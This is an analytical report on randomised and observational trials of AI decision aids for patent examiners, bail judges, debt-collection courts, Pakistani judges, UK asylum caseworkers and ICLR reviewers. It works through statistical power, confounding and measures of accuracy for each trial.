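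Checking 10,000 applications sounds like plenty, but an examiner's errors tend to go together. A careless examiner's 25 files say less about the tool than 25 files from different people would. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the variance of the result, compared with the same number of unrelated files. With $m$ files per examiner and a within-examiner correlation of $\rho$, it is

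$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+24\times0.05=2.2.$$

With an average error rate of 20%, even a correlation of 0.05 would mean that roughly two thirds of examiners have individual error rates between 11% and 29%.

With $k$ examiners in each group and an error rate of $p$, the smallest change that the trial can reliably detect is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{km}}
=2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.2\times0.8\times2.2}{200\times25}}\approx0.033,$$

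or 3.3 percentage points. The factor of 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a change of this size at the usual 5% significance level. More examiners improve precision more than extra files from the same ones do.

| Examiners | Files checked per examiner | Total files | Smallest reliably detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 4.2 points |
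| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 2.9 points |

Even if reviewers checked an unlimited number of files from 400 examiners, the figure would fall only to about 2.5 points. Randomising by case would lower it to about 2.2 points with the original 10,000 files, provided the tool helped all examiners equally and one case didn't affect the next.

These figures assume that the reviewers' labels are perfect. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the examiners', the smallest detectable change in the true error rate rises from 3.3 to about 3.9 percentage points. Even with perfect labels, the study would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant effect if the tool prevented one error in ten, lowering the rate from 20% to 18%. A non-significant result would therefore not show that the tool makes no difference.

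If two reviewers each spent 20 hours on every application, the reviews would take 400,000 hours in total. Examiners spent about 77% of their working time on examination in fiscal year 2025, according to USPTO slides. At that rate, the reviews would occupy about 250 examiners for a year, or nearly 3% of the workforce. The office could save much of that time by asking reviewers a narrower question, such as whether the examiner missed a document that defeats the broadest claim.

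A similar design suits disability claims because software in many state offices has assigned them to examiners in rotation. Claimants can add evidence on appeal, so reviewers should see only what was in the file when the examiner decided.

Random assignment is harder in hearing offices because staff run Insight on draft decisions, and judges with and without access might share the same staff. Randomising whole offices avoids this problem. Suppose 100 offices take part, reviewers check 100 decisions from each, and the correlation within an office is only 0.02. The design effect is still about 3 because each office contributes so many files. With the same 20% error rate, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 3.9 points.

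### When quotas change with the tool

If a tool saves time, managers may raise examiners' decision quotas. If only the examiners with the tool get a higher quota, the trial measures the combined effect of the tool and the quota.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman give evidence that the quota could matter a great deal. US patent examiners get less time per application as they move up the federal pay scale. For artificial-intelligence inventions, the allowance fell from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman compared the decisions of about 9,000 examiners before and after promotion, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As the time allowed fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the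 researchers accounted for experience.

The extra patents seem to have been weaker. With less time, examiners based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness, which is slow to establish because it often requires combining several earlier documents. Frakes and Wasserman also looked at inventions whose owners sought patents in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. US patents granted by grade 14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to win approval at both foreign offices than those granted by grade 7 examiners.

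Promotion can also reduce supervision, which might make examiners more lenient. At the highest grades, they can sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. But grants also rose after earlier promotions that brought no such power. Grants then tended to fall as examiners stayed in a grade, which fits examiners learning to cope with a tighter time limit better than it fits steadily weaker supervision. Informal supervision may still explain part of the increase. The study is good evidence that time pressure raises grants, but it isn't enough to predict exactly how a higher quota would affect examiners who have AI search.

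The USPTO changed both examiners' workloads and their tools in fiscal year 2026, so its before-and-after figures mix the effects of both. From 1 October 2025, it expected examiners to meet 100% of their production goal instead of 95% (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026, *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means*). According to USPTO slides, it also raised the seniority factor for the three most senior examiner categories from 1.35 to 1.45, which cuts their time per application by about 7%. In March 2026, the office said it would start giving examiners new AI tools for search and pre-examination within weeks (Robertson, 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*).

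An office can separate the two effects by drawing lots for both the tool and the quota. Suppose it divides 400 examiners into four groups of 100 and finds these error rates:

| | Old quota | Higher quota |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 26% |
| With the tool | 15% | 20% |

The tool prevents five or six errors per 100 files, and the higher quota causes about as many. If the office had compared only unaided examiners on the old quota with aided examiners on the higher one, it would have found a 20% error rate in both groups and wrongly concluded that the tool did nothing. With 25 files checked per examiner, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 4.7 percentage points between any two groups. An office that can't run four groups can give everyone the same quota and measure the tool's effect at that workload.

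If the agency will introduce the tool only together with a higher quota, applicants will experience the combined effect, so it is worth measuring. But this measurement doesn't separate the tool's effect from the quota's, so a good result doesn't show that the quota was harmless.

### A partial experiment in Brazil

A pilot in the Brazilian state of Ceará assigned cases at random but did not randomise which clerks had access to the AI tool. After each ruling, court clerks prepare the paperwork needed to carry it out, such as a summons or a notice to the parties. The court's MIDAS software groups rulings with similar wording so that clerks can prepare the paperwork in batches. Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (*AI and Judicial Productivity*, 2026) studied 62 clerks in Fortaleza for about six weeks in 2025. Of these, 37 used MIDAS for some or all of their work and 25 worked in the usual way.

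A script randomly removed some rulings from the groups that MIDAS had formed and sent them to clerks who didn't have the tool. The clerks with MIDAS produced about 10 more documents a day, or roughly 37% more, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from less than one document a day to about 19.

The software was not randomly assigned to clerks. Pierri and colleagues report no systematic selection, but the 37 clerks who got it may already have been faster. The analysis includes a *random effect* for each clerk, which allows for differences in individual speed but assumes that those differences are unrelated to who got the software, so it can't correct for a faster group. With data on output from before the pilot, the researchers could have compared how much each group improved.

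Rulings were also not fully randomly assigned. Urgent rulings could not wait for MIDAS to collect similar ones, so most went to clerks without it. Urgent rulings made up 44% of those clerks' work but only 2% of the MIDAS group's. Adjusting for urgency and type of ruling barely changed the estimate. This is reassuring, but two urgent rulings of the same type can still take very different amounts of work.

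Pierri and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because 22 of the 37 clerks with MIDAS also did some work in the usual way. This would be right if the two groups of clerks were otherwise alike, but the estimate could be too high if the MIDAS group was faster from the start.

The pilot measured output, so it can't show whether the clerks' paperwork became more or less accurate. If MIDAS groups rulings wrongly, that should mainly waste time, because the judge has already ruled and a clerk still controls the paperwork. The stakes will be higher in the statewide randomised trial that the court now plans, because it will also test a tool that helps judges draft their decisions.

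## Is a judge with AI more accurate than a judge or an AI alone?

A court with a risk score can leave the judge to decide alone, show the judge the score, or follow the score automatically. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how to compare all three using an experiment that tests only the first two. They applied the method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where many outcomes can't be observed because of what the judge decided (the problem of selective labels). Showing the judge the score did not significantly improve accuracy, and following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did.

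### The Dane County trial

The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions have adopted. It is a simple points table based on age and nine facts about a person's charges and criminal record. It gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The score for missing court adds one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, two for a missed court date in the past two years (four if there were several), and one for an older missed date. Local rules then convert the results into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no money up front.

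The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Staff printed the PSA report for the judge if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of them, so "the judge" here is essentially one person. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and looked at whether each person missed court, was arrested again, or was arrested again for a violent crime.

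### How hidden errors cancel out

The method judges each decision by what the person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail is a false positive if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. A signature bond is a false negative if a new arrest follows. Let $FN$ and $FP$ be the shares of all cases that end in each error, and let $\lambda$ be the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. The cost of errors is then

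$$R=FN+\lambda\,FP.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, $\lambda$ is 1 and $R$ is simply the share of wrong decisions.

Because of selective labels, researchers can count false negatives but not false positives. However, everyone who would have stayed out of trouble received either a signature bond, which is a true negative ($TN$), or cash bail, which is a false positive. So $TN+FP$ is the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Random assignment makes that share the same, on average, with and without the score. Any rise in true negatives must therefore come with an equal fall in false positives:

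$$FP_{\text{with}}-FP_{\text{without}}=-(TN_{\text{with}}-TN_{\text{without}}).$$

Substituting this into the cost formula leaves only quantities that researchers can observe:

$$R_{\text{with}}-R_{\text{without}}=(FN_{\text{with}}-FN_{\text{without}})-\lambda\,(TN_{\text{with}}-TN_{\text{without}}).$$

Chan and colleagues used the same cancellation to compare radiologists. They could calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number in each group.

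Slides with the same title by Imai (2025), one of the researchers, give counts that make it possible to do the calculation by hand.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

With $\lambda=1$, the change in the share of wrong decisions is

$$\left(\frac{202}{948}-\frac{211}{943}\right)-\left(\frac{503}{948}-\frac{494}{943}\right)\approx-0.017,$$

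or 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nine fewer errors per 100 cases to between five and six more. The published analysis uses slightly different data and adjusts for people's characteristics. It also found no significant change, whichever outcome the researchers used and whether they looked at everyone or separately by race or gender.

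### The same amount of bail for different people

The score did influence the judge. An earlier draft with the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
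| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, but the share of people given cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. When the score recommended bail, seeing it raised the judge's use of bail from 43% to 52%. When the score recommended a signature bond, seeing it lowered the judge's use of bail from 15% to 11%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a court that monitored only its overall bail rate would have concluded that the score had no influence.

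The table also implies that the score changed about 5.6% of decisions, if it only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation. Even if every change had corrected an error, accuracy would have risen by only 5.6 points. The analysis had a seven-point margin of error, so it would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting that gain. The trial was therefore too small to detect realistic gains, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it reasonably powered. The small share of decisions that changed is better evidence than this analysis that the score made little difference to accuracy.

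The judge, Hanson, had expected more from the PSA. He called it "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When Greiner asked near the end of the study how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail, Hanson replied, "I'd be astonished."

The full trial found no such effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports new arrests in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. The judge's decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the score and 58% when he did not. When these results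 came out, the county had been printing the score in all eligible cases for four years, after a change Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, but researchers can still calculate what the score would have recommended in every case. When that recommendation matches the judge's decision, both are right or both are wrong, so only the cases where they differ affect the comparison.

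When the judge was not shown the score, he or she gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended bail, so researchers can see how those people behaved. The judge also set bail for 89 people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done if given signature bonds.

Let $a$ be the share of all cases in which the score recommended bail, the judge gave a signature bond and no new arrest followed, so that the judge was right. Let $b$ be the share in which the same disagreement ended in a new arrest, so that the score was right. Let $u$ be the share in which the judge set bail against the score's advice. If everyone in this last group would have had a new arrest, the judge was right about all of them. If none would have, the score was. The difference in cost must therefore satisfy

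$$\lambda(a-u)-b\;\le\;R_{\text{score}}-R_{\text{judge}}\;\le\;\lambda a+u-b.$$

Suppose 60 of the 195 people had a new arrest and 135 did not. If both errors are equally bad, the score would have made between 14 fewer and 164 more errors than the judge, depending on the other 89 people. If unnecessary bail is twice as bad as a missed risk, and so counts as two errors, the score does worse than the judge by at least $2\times(135-89)-60=32$, whatever those 89 people would have done.

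The distance between the limits is $(1+\lambda)u$, so the comparison is more informative when the judge rarely sets bail against the score's advice. The judge did this in 7.4% of cases after seeing the score and 9.4% of cases without it, so the group with the score provides data on the behavior of more of the people whom the score would release. Because cases were assigned at random, researchers can combine the two groups to tighten the limits.

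With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better than the score if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. The corresponding thresholds in the 2024 draft were 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The score was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

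The researchers conclude that the score was less accurate than the judge, but that conclusion is too strong for new arrests. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than unnecessary bail cannot tell from these results which was better. The judge's advantage is clearer for violent crime, but this is partly because only about 5% of people had a new violent arrest, so almost any extra use of bail counts as an error.

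### Race

The PSA does not use race as an input. Among non-white people, the score alone would still have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting new arrests, mostly by recommending unnecessary bail. The difference was not significant among white people, but this does not establish that the score's disadvantage was larger for non-white people, because the two results could differ by chance. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Imai attributes inequities in cash bail to social factors, particularly those that affect criminal history. The PSA relies heavily on criminal history, so leaving out race does not keep such inequities out of its recommendations.

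Showing judges the score did not significantly change accuracy for either group. Any racial disparity in the score would matter much more if courts followed the score automatically.

### Would recalibrating the score help?

Greiner told the Gazette that the score seemed to be set too harshly, predicting misbehaviour too often. The researchers argue that recalibration could fix this, and Imai adds that an algorithm is much easier to understand and correct than a human. The agreement table supports their diagnosis, since the score recommended bail in 36% of cases while the judge imposed it in about 25%.

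Recalibrating the score would change how strict it is, but not how well it ranks people by risk. Unlike the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the Dane County comparison did not equalise strictness, so the score may look worse partly because of where its designers put the cutoff. A fairer test would set the cutoff so that the score recommended bail for 25% of people.

Some evidence suggests that the score also ranked people poorly. Danser and colleagues found that rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score, but they could observe only people who had spent some time out of jail. If the judge released high-scoring people only when other facts suggested they were safe, the score would look weaker than it was. Danser and colleagues present poor ranking as a likely but not certain explanation for the trial's result.

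Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where it would be worth showing the judge the score. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see it only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence warning was present. This would prevent about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it.

### What the measure of accuracy leaves out

Bail may not prevent a crime even when someone is correctly predicted to commit one, because some people pay cash bail and go free. The method counts bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, including those who pay bail and are arrested anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To count only the arrests that bail prevents, researchers would need to know what each person would do under both decisions, which takes stronger assumptions. Danser and colleagues estimate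 that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even a perfect risk score could not have reduced crime much in Dane County.

The calculation also assumes that the score affects people only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the design guarantees this, but the county's procedures cast doubt on it. The PSA report also recommended how closely staff should supervise people after release. Greiner and colleagues found that when the judge referred someone for supervision without specifying a level, as was usual, staff automatically used the report's level in even-numbered cases and their own judgement in odd-numbered ones.

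If this difference in supervision prevented a new arrest in one of every 100 cases, false negatives would fall by one point and true negatives would rise by one. The formula would then show a two-point gain in accuracy even if no bail decision had changed. If the difference led to more new arrests instead, it would hide a real improvement.

Hanson also said that he became better at guessing what the score would have been in odd-numbered cases, which is one drawback of randomising by case. If he used those guesses, the comparison group was partly aided, and the trial would understate the effect of introducing the score in a court that had never used one.

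### Other judges and other tools

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who review a wider body of research, similarly find that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm.

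Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found frequent overrides and no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time. They did not search the literature systematically, and most of the studies are American. The only randomised field trial they found was the Dane County trial, which involved one commissioner, so their conclusion depends heavily on that trial and on weaker studies.

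Another judge might have used the score differently. The review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, while others did worse. Those who did better were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address did little to predict misconduct. Hanson may have had little to gain from the score if he already judged risk well. A weaker judge might have gained more, or might have ignored the score when it was right.

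The trial is an even poorer guide to language models. The PSA condenses a few facts that the judge could often find elsewhere, whereas a language model can read the whole file, summarise it and draft reasons. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave one model, Llama 3, only the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and bail. It recommended unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge imposed it. But the model is now several generations old, had none of the police or defence evidence available at the hearing, and never advised the judge.

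Reference labels make the three-way comparison easier in patent and disability cases. Evaluators can run the tool on the labelled files and measure its accuracy directly, because the labels give the correct answer whatever the examiner decided.

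## What have trials of language-model assistants found?

Researchers have used reference labels to compare a person, a language model and the two together in one kind of court case, the debt-collection default judgment. In a trial, the Los Angeles court's Default Assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate, but the reviewers were law students. Trials with officials doing real work, in Pakistan's courts and the UK asylum system, produced better evidence about speed than about decision quality.

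### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues first established which files were defective. With the court's judges and attorneys, they wrote guidelines that split seven legal requirements into smaller questions. Three law students then independently checked each of the 188 files, taking about 14 minutes per file, and the majority answer on each requirement became the reference label.

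Before the majority vote, the students agreed on 88% to 100% of files, depending on the requirement. This sounds better than it is, because most files are sound and two careless reviewers who approved everything would also agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance. For one requirement, the balance on the debt, observed agreement was 92% and chance alone would have produced about 84%, so

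$$\kappa=\frac{0.92-0.84}{1-0.84}=0.5.$$

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five requirements on which students found any defects, so a few of the final labels are probably wrong.

Besides the 4% of files that the court should have refused, 10% contained requests for more money than the original complaint supported, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The court's mistakes mostly favoured creditors. The researchers picked 92 of the files from requests for judgment without knowing the results. The court had granted all 92, including six with defects serious enough for refusal.

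For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 66 other law students to work with or without the Default Assistant. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and software checks that each passage the model quotes appears in the file before the model makes a recommendation. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed up to 12 files, with ten minutes per file. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group.

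| Requirement | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of companies that have owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
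| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Once the tool has found a payment date, a person can check it in seconds. Students with the tool did one to three points better than the tool alone on six requirements, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The students also followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations.

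Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. For the last payment date, 32 of the 204 reviews involved a defective file. The published rates imply that unaided students correctly rejected about 29 of these and wrongly rejected about 42 sound files. Students with the tool correctly rejected about 31 defective files, only about two more, and wrongly rejected about 23 sound ones, about 19 fewer. Among the 11 reviews of files with defects that should have prevented any judgment, aided students caught nine and unaided students eight.

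This matters because the court has the opposite problem, approving too much. The best sign that the tool could help with that came from requests for too much money, where aided students caught 17 of 18 and unaided students caught 11. Aided students also wrongly rejected 9% of sound requests, compared with 7% for unaided students.

The time saving may not carry over to the court either. Unaided students took about 49 seconds per requirement, or nearly six minutes per file, and the tool cut the time per file to a little over four minutes. The court's attorneys already take about four minutes. Worledge and colleagues suggest that with so little time, attorneys might use the tool to catch more defects instead of finishing sooner. Attorneys also have far more practice than the students, but they don't normally work from the checklist that both groups of students received.

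The researchers also tested the tool alone for bias by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They now plan a year-long study at the court, which should show how attorneys use the tool once they are familiar with it.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports on a trial in Pakistan with 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts, about half of all those in the country. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws, adds the ten most relevant passages to the judge's question, and cites them in its answer.

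The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. The largest, with 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it. Another 180 got JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

Training greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Judges with the specific training logged in about 56 times on average, compared with ten times for judges who had the tool but only the general course, but most of the trained judges had started in March or September 2024, while the other groups started in February 2025. Forty weeks after getting access, the gap was smaller: trained judges had logged in nearly 60 times and the others about 20. By then trained judges had sent more than 200 prompts each and the others fewer than 50.

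In a later survey, 55% of judges in the comparison group said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. Access to JudgeGPT with training raised this share by 13 points. Because the trial compares judges who had JudgeGPT with colleagues who often used other AI tools, it probably understates the effect of AI compared with no AI. The survey analysis includes 73% of the trained judges but only 53% and 58% of the other two groups. The researchers calculated that the missing answers could put the increase anywhere from 2 to 32 points, but would be unlikely to eliminate it.

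In the chat logs, an average of 40% of a judge's conversations included general legal questions, such as whether a claimant must appear in person. Judges asked the tool to improve existing text in 17% of conversations, draft new text in 15%, find legal sources in 12%, and say how to decide a particular case in 8%. Trained judges, who had been warned that models often invent answers to general legal questions, asked fewer of these and used the tool more for editing and summarising. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges handed important parts of their job to the tool, such as by asking it to choose the outcome or to write the reasons with little guidance.

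### Did the judges close more cases?

Pakistan's court statistics count cases by district and not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues couldn't simply compare the three groups' output. They compared districts instead, using the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and training in March 2024. With $S_d$ for that share, they estimated

$$Y_{dt}=\beta\,(S_d\times \text{Post}_t)+\alpha_d+\gamma_t+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_{dt}.$$

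$Y_{dt}$ is the number of cases that district $d$ closed in year $t$, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 in 2024 and 0 in the three years before. The other terms control for each district's usual output, changes that affected all districts in a year, and the number of judges. The estimate of $\beta$ was 9,239. In the median district, 20% of judges had the tool and training, which implies $0.20\times9{,}239\approx1{,}848$ extra cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

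This is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned judges, because a district's share also depends on how many of its judges volunteered. If 12 of 20 judges volunteer in one district and 2 of 20 in another, and half of the volunteers in each get the tool, the shares are 30% and 5%. That gap comes from the difference in volunteering, even though a lottery chose which volunteers got the tool. Districts with many keen judges may also have been adopting other reforms.

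The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial, which is reassuring. But the number of cases closed nationally rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 million to 5.0 million, and if the cause of that rise affected some districts more than others, the estimate could be wrong. Allowing the 2024 change to vary with the share of judges who volunteered would make the comparison depend more on the lottery.

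The estimate is also surprisingly large. An average district has about 20 judges, so a 20% share is four judges. If those four produced all the extra output, each closed roughly 450 more cases a year, about a third more than the average judge. Trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, so this would mean about two extra cases per prompt. One good draft might help with many similar cases, and trained judges might have passed on ideas to colleagues, but such a large gain from so little use needs more explanation.

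Another problem is that the published summary statistics give the district share an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't be more than 1. The mistake may be only in that table. But if the same numbers went into the main analysis, a few extreme districts could have driven the result, and the 6.3% figure would be unreliable. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region. It was also positive, but much less certain, in an alternative analysis that used the logarithm of the number of trained judges. An increase in output is therefore plausible, but its size is doubtful.

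### Did the quality of decisions hold up?

Mehmood and colleagues argue that the extra output did not lower quality, citing a slight fall in appeals as part of their evidence. The average district had 19.4 appeals per 1,000 closed cases, and having 20% of judges trained was associated with about 0.17 fewer. This difference could be due to chance ($p=0.08$, or 0.46 after the strictest correction for testing several outcomes), so it is better described as no clear change.

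Taken at face value, the estimate rules out a large rise in appeals. But it relies on the same district shares as the estimate for closed cases, and appeals are a poor measure of accuracy. The researchers could not yet see how often higher courts overturned the judges' decisions.

The other evidence comes from written opinions that judges submitted during the courses. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, with no indication of which came first. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges with JudgeGPT and 42% for judges without access. The difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. The analysis includes only 259 of the 1,559 judges, and they may not be typical.

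Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the model's comparisons. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But the lawyers and the model judged only the text, for qualities such as clarity and legal reasoning. They could not tell whether a judge had described the evidence correctly, so a judge who used AI to improve the writing of a wrong decision might score higher than before.

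Nobody re-examined the cases, although reference labels would be very useful here because the judges were randomly assigned. Reviewers could check 25 random files from each of the 182 judges without access and each of 182 trained judges. Under the assumptions in the example with 400 patent examiners, they could reliably detect a change in the error rate of about 3.5 percentage points.

Such a study would have been easier while judges were using the tool heavily. Monthly users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and fell to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 accounts. The logs can't show whether the other users gave up on AI or moved to newer tools.

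### Summaries for asylum caseworkers

The UK Home Office interviews asylum applicants about why they fear returning home, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools that the ministry built for its caseworkers. One summarises the transcript, and the other searches official guidance to answer questions about conditions in the applicant's country. The summary tool used a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

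The ministry tested the summaries in two offices in 2024, in two eight-week phases. The summaries were available to 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase also had 15 caseworkers without them. Caseworkers with summaries reported reviewing a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies that the others took about 72 minutes. In a separate pilot in two other offices, the search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

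The design can't firmly establish these savings, though they may be real. The ministry chose offices that were available, and the published evaluation mentions no random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Caseworkers also recorded their own times.

The ministry also had specialists check every summary before caseworkers saw it, and they withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way, outside the pilot. If long or confusing interviews were the most likely to produce faulty summaries, this left easier cases in the group with summaries, while the comparison group kept its hard ones. The reported saving also leaves out the specialists' time. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by a campaign group critical of the tools, points out that nobody knows whether the faulty summaries were concentrated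 among certain nationalities, languages or complex cases.

To measure quality, the ministry's reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and approved a similar proportion of each. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had no effect on quality, but the pilot was too small to support this. Caseworkers recorded only 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Even if reviewers had checked every one, and 20% of decisions were normally faulty, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be

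$$2.8\sqrt{0.2\times0.8\left(\frac{1}{334}+\frac{1}{95}\right)}\approx0.13,$$

or 13 percentage points. The real figure would be higher, because the ministry checked only a sample and each caseworker's errors tend to go together. The summaries could have caused many wrong decisions without the check revealing it.

Caseworkers' opinions were mixed. Of the 26 who answered a survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Some said it saved little time because it did not show where in the transcript each point came from. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues describe, supports this complaint. AI highlighting of legal documents saved 30% of the students' time without a measurable loss of quality, while AI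 summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

The ministry recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full launch and evaluating them again afterwards. *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that all asylum caseworkers already had the search tool and that the summary tool would follow in the new year.

### Feedback for conference reviewers

Like courts and patent offices, scientific conferences receive more submissions than they can review carefully. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and usually assigned four reviewers to each. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that comments on the review instead of judging the paper. The tool used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find vague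 criticisms, questions that the paper already answers, and rude remarks. It then suggested fixes, which reviewers could ignore.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of those in the comparison group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were chosen but received no feedback, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve. Reviewers revised at least $5{,}031/22{,}467=22.4\%$ of all the chosen reviews, so the intention-to-treat effect is at least 13 percentage points, and probably less than the published difference of 17.

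Being chosen for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Thakkar and colleagues also report an increase of 80 words among reviewers who revised their reviews after getting feedback, but those reviewers chose to revise and may have been more conscientious.

In the most impressive result, two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. This result has a similar weakness, because the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. It shows that following the advice usually made a review better, but about three quarters of reviewers who got feedback made no substantial changes. The test also didn't include revisions that reviewers made without AI. A fairer test of the tool would compare random samples of final reviews from both groups.

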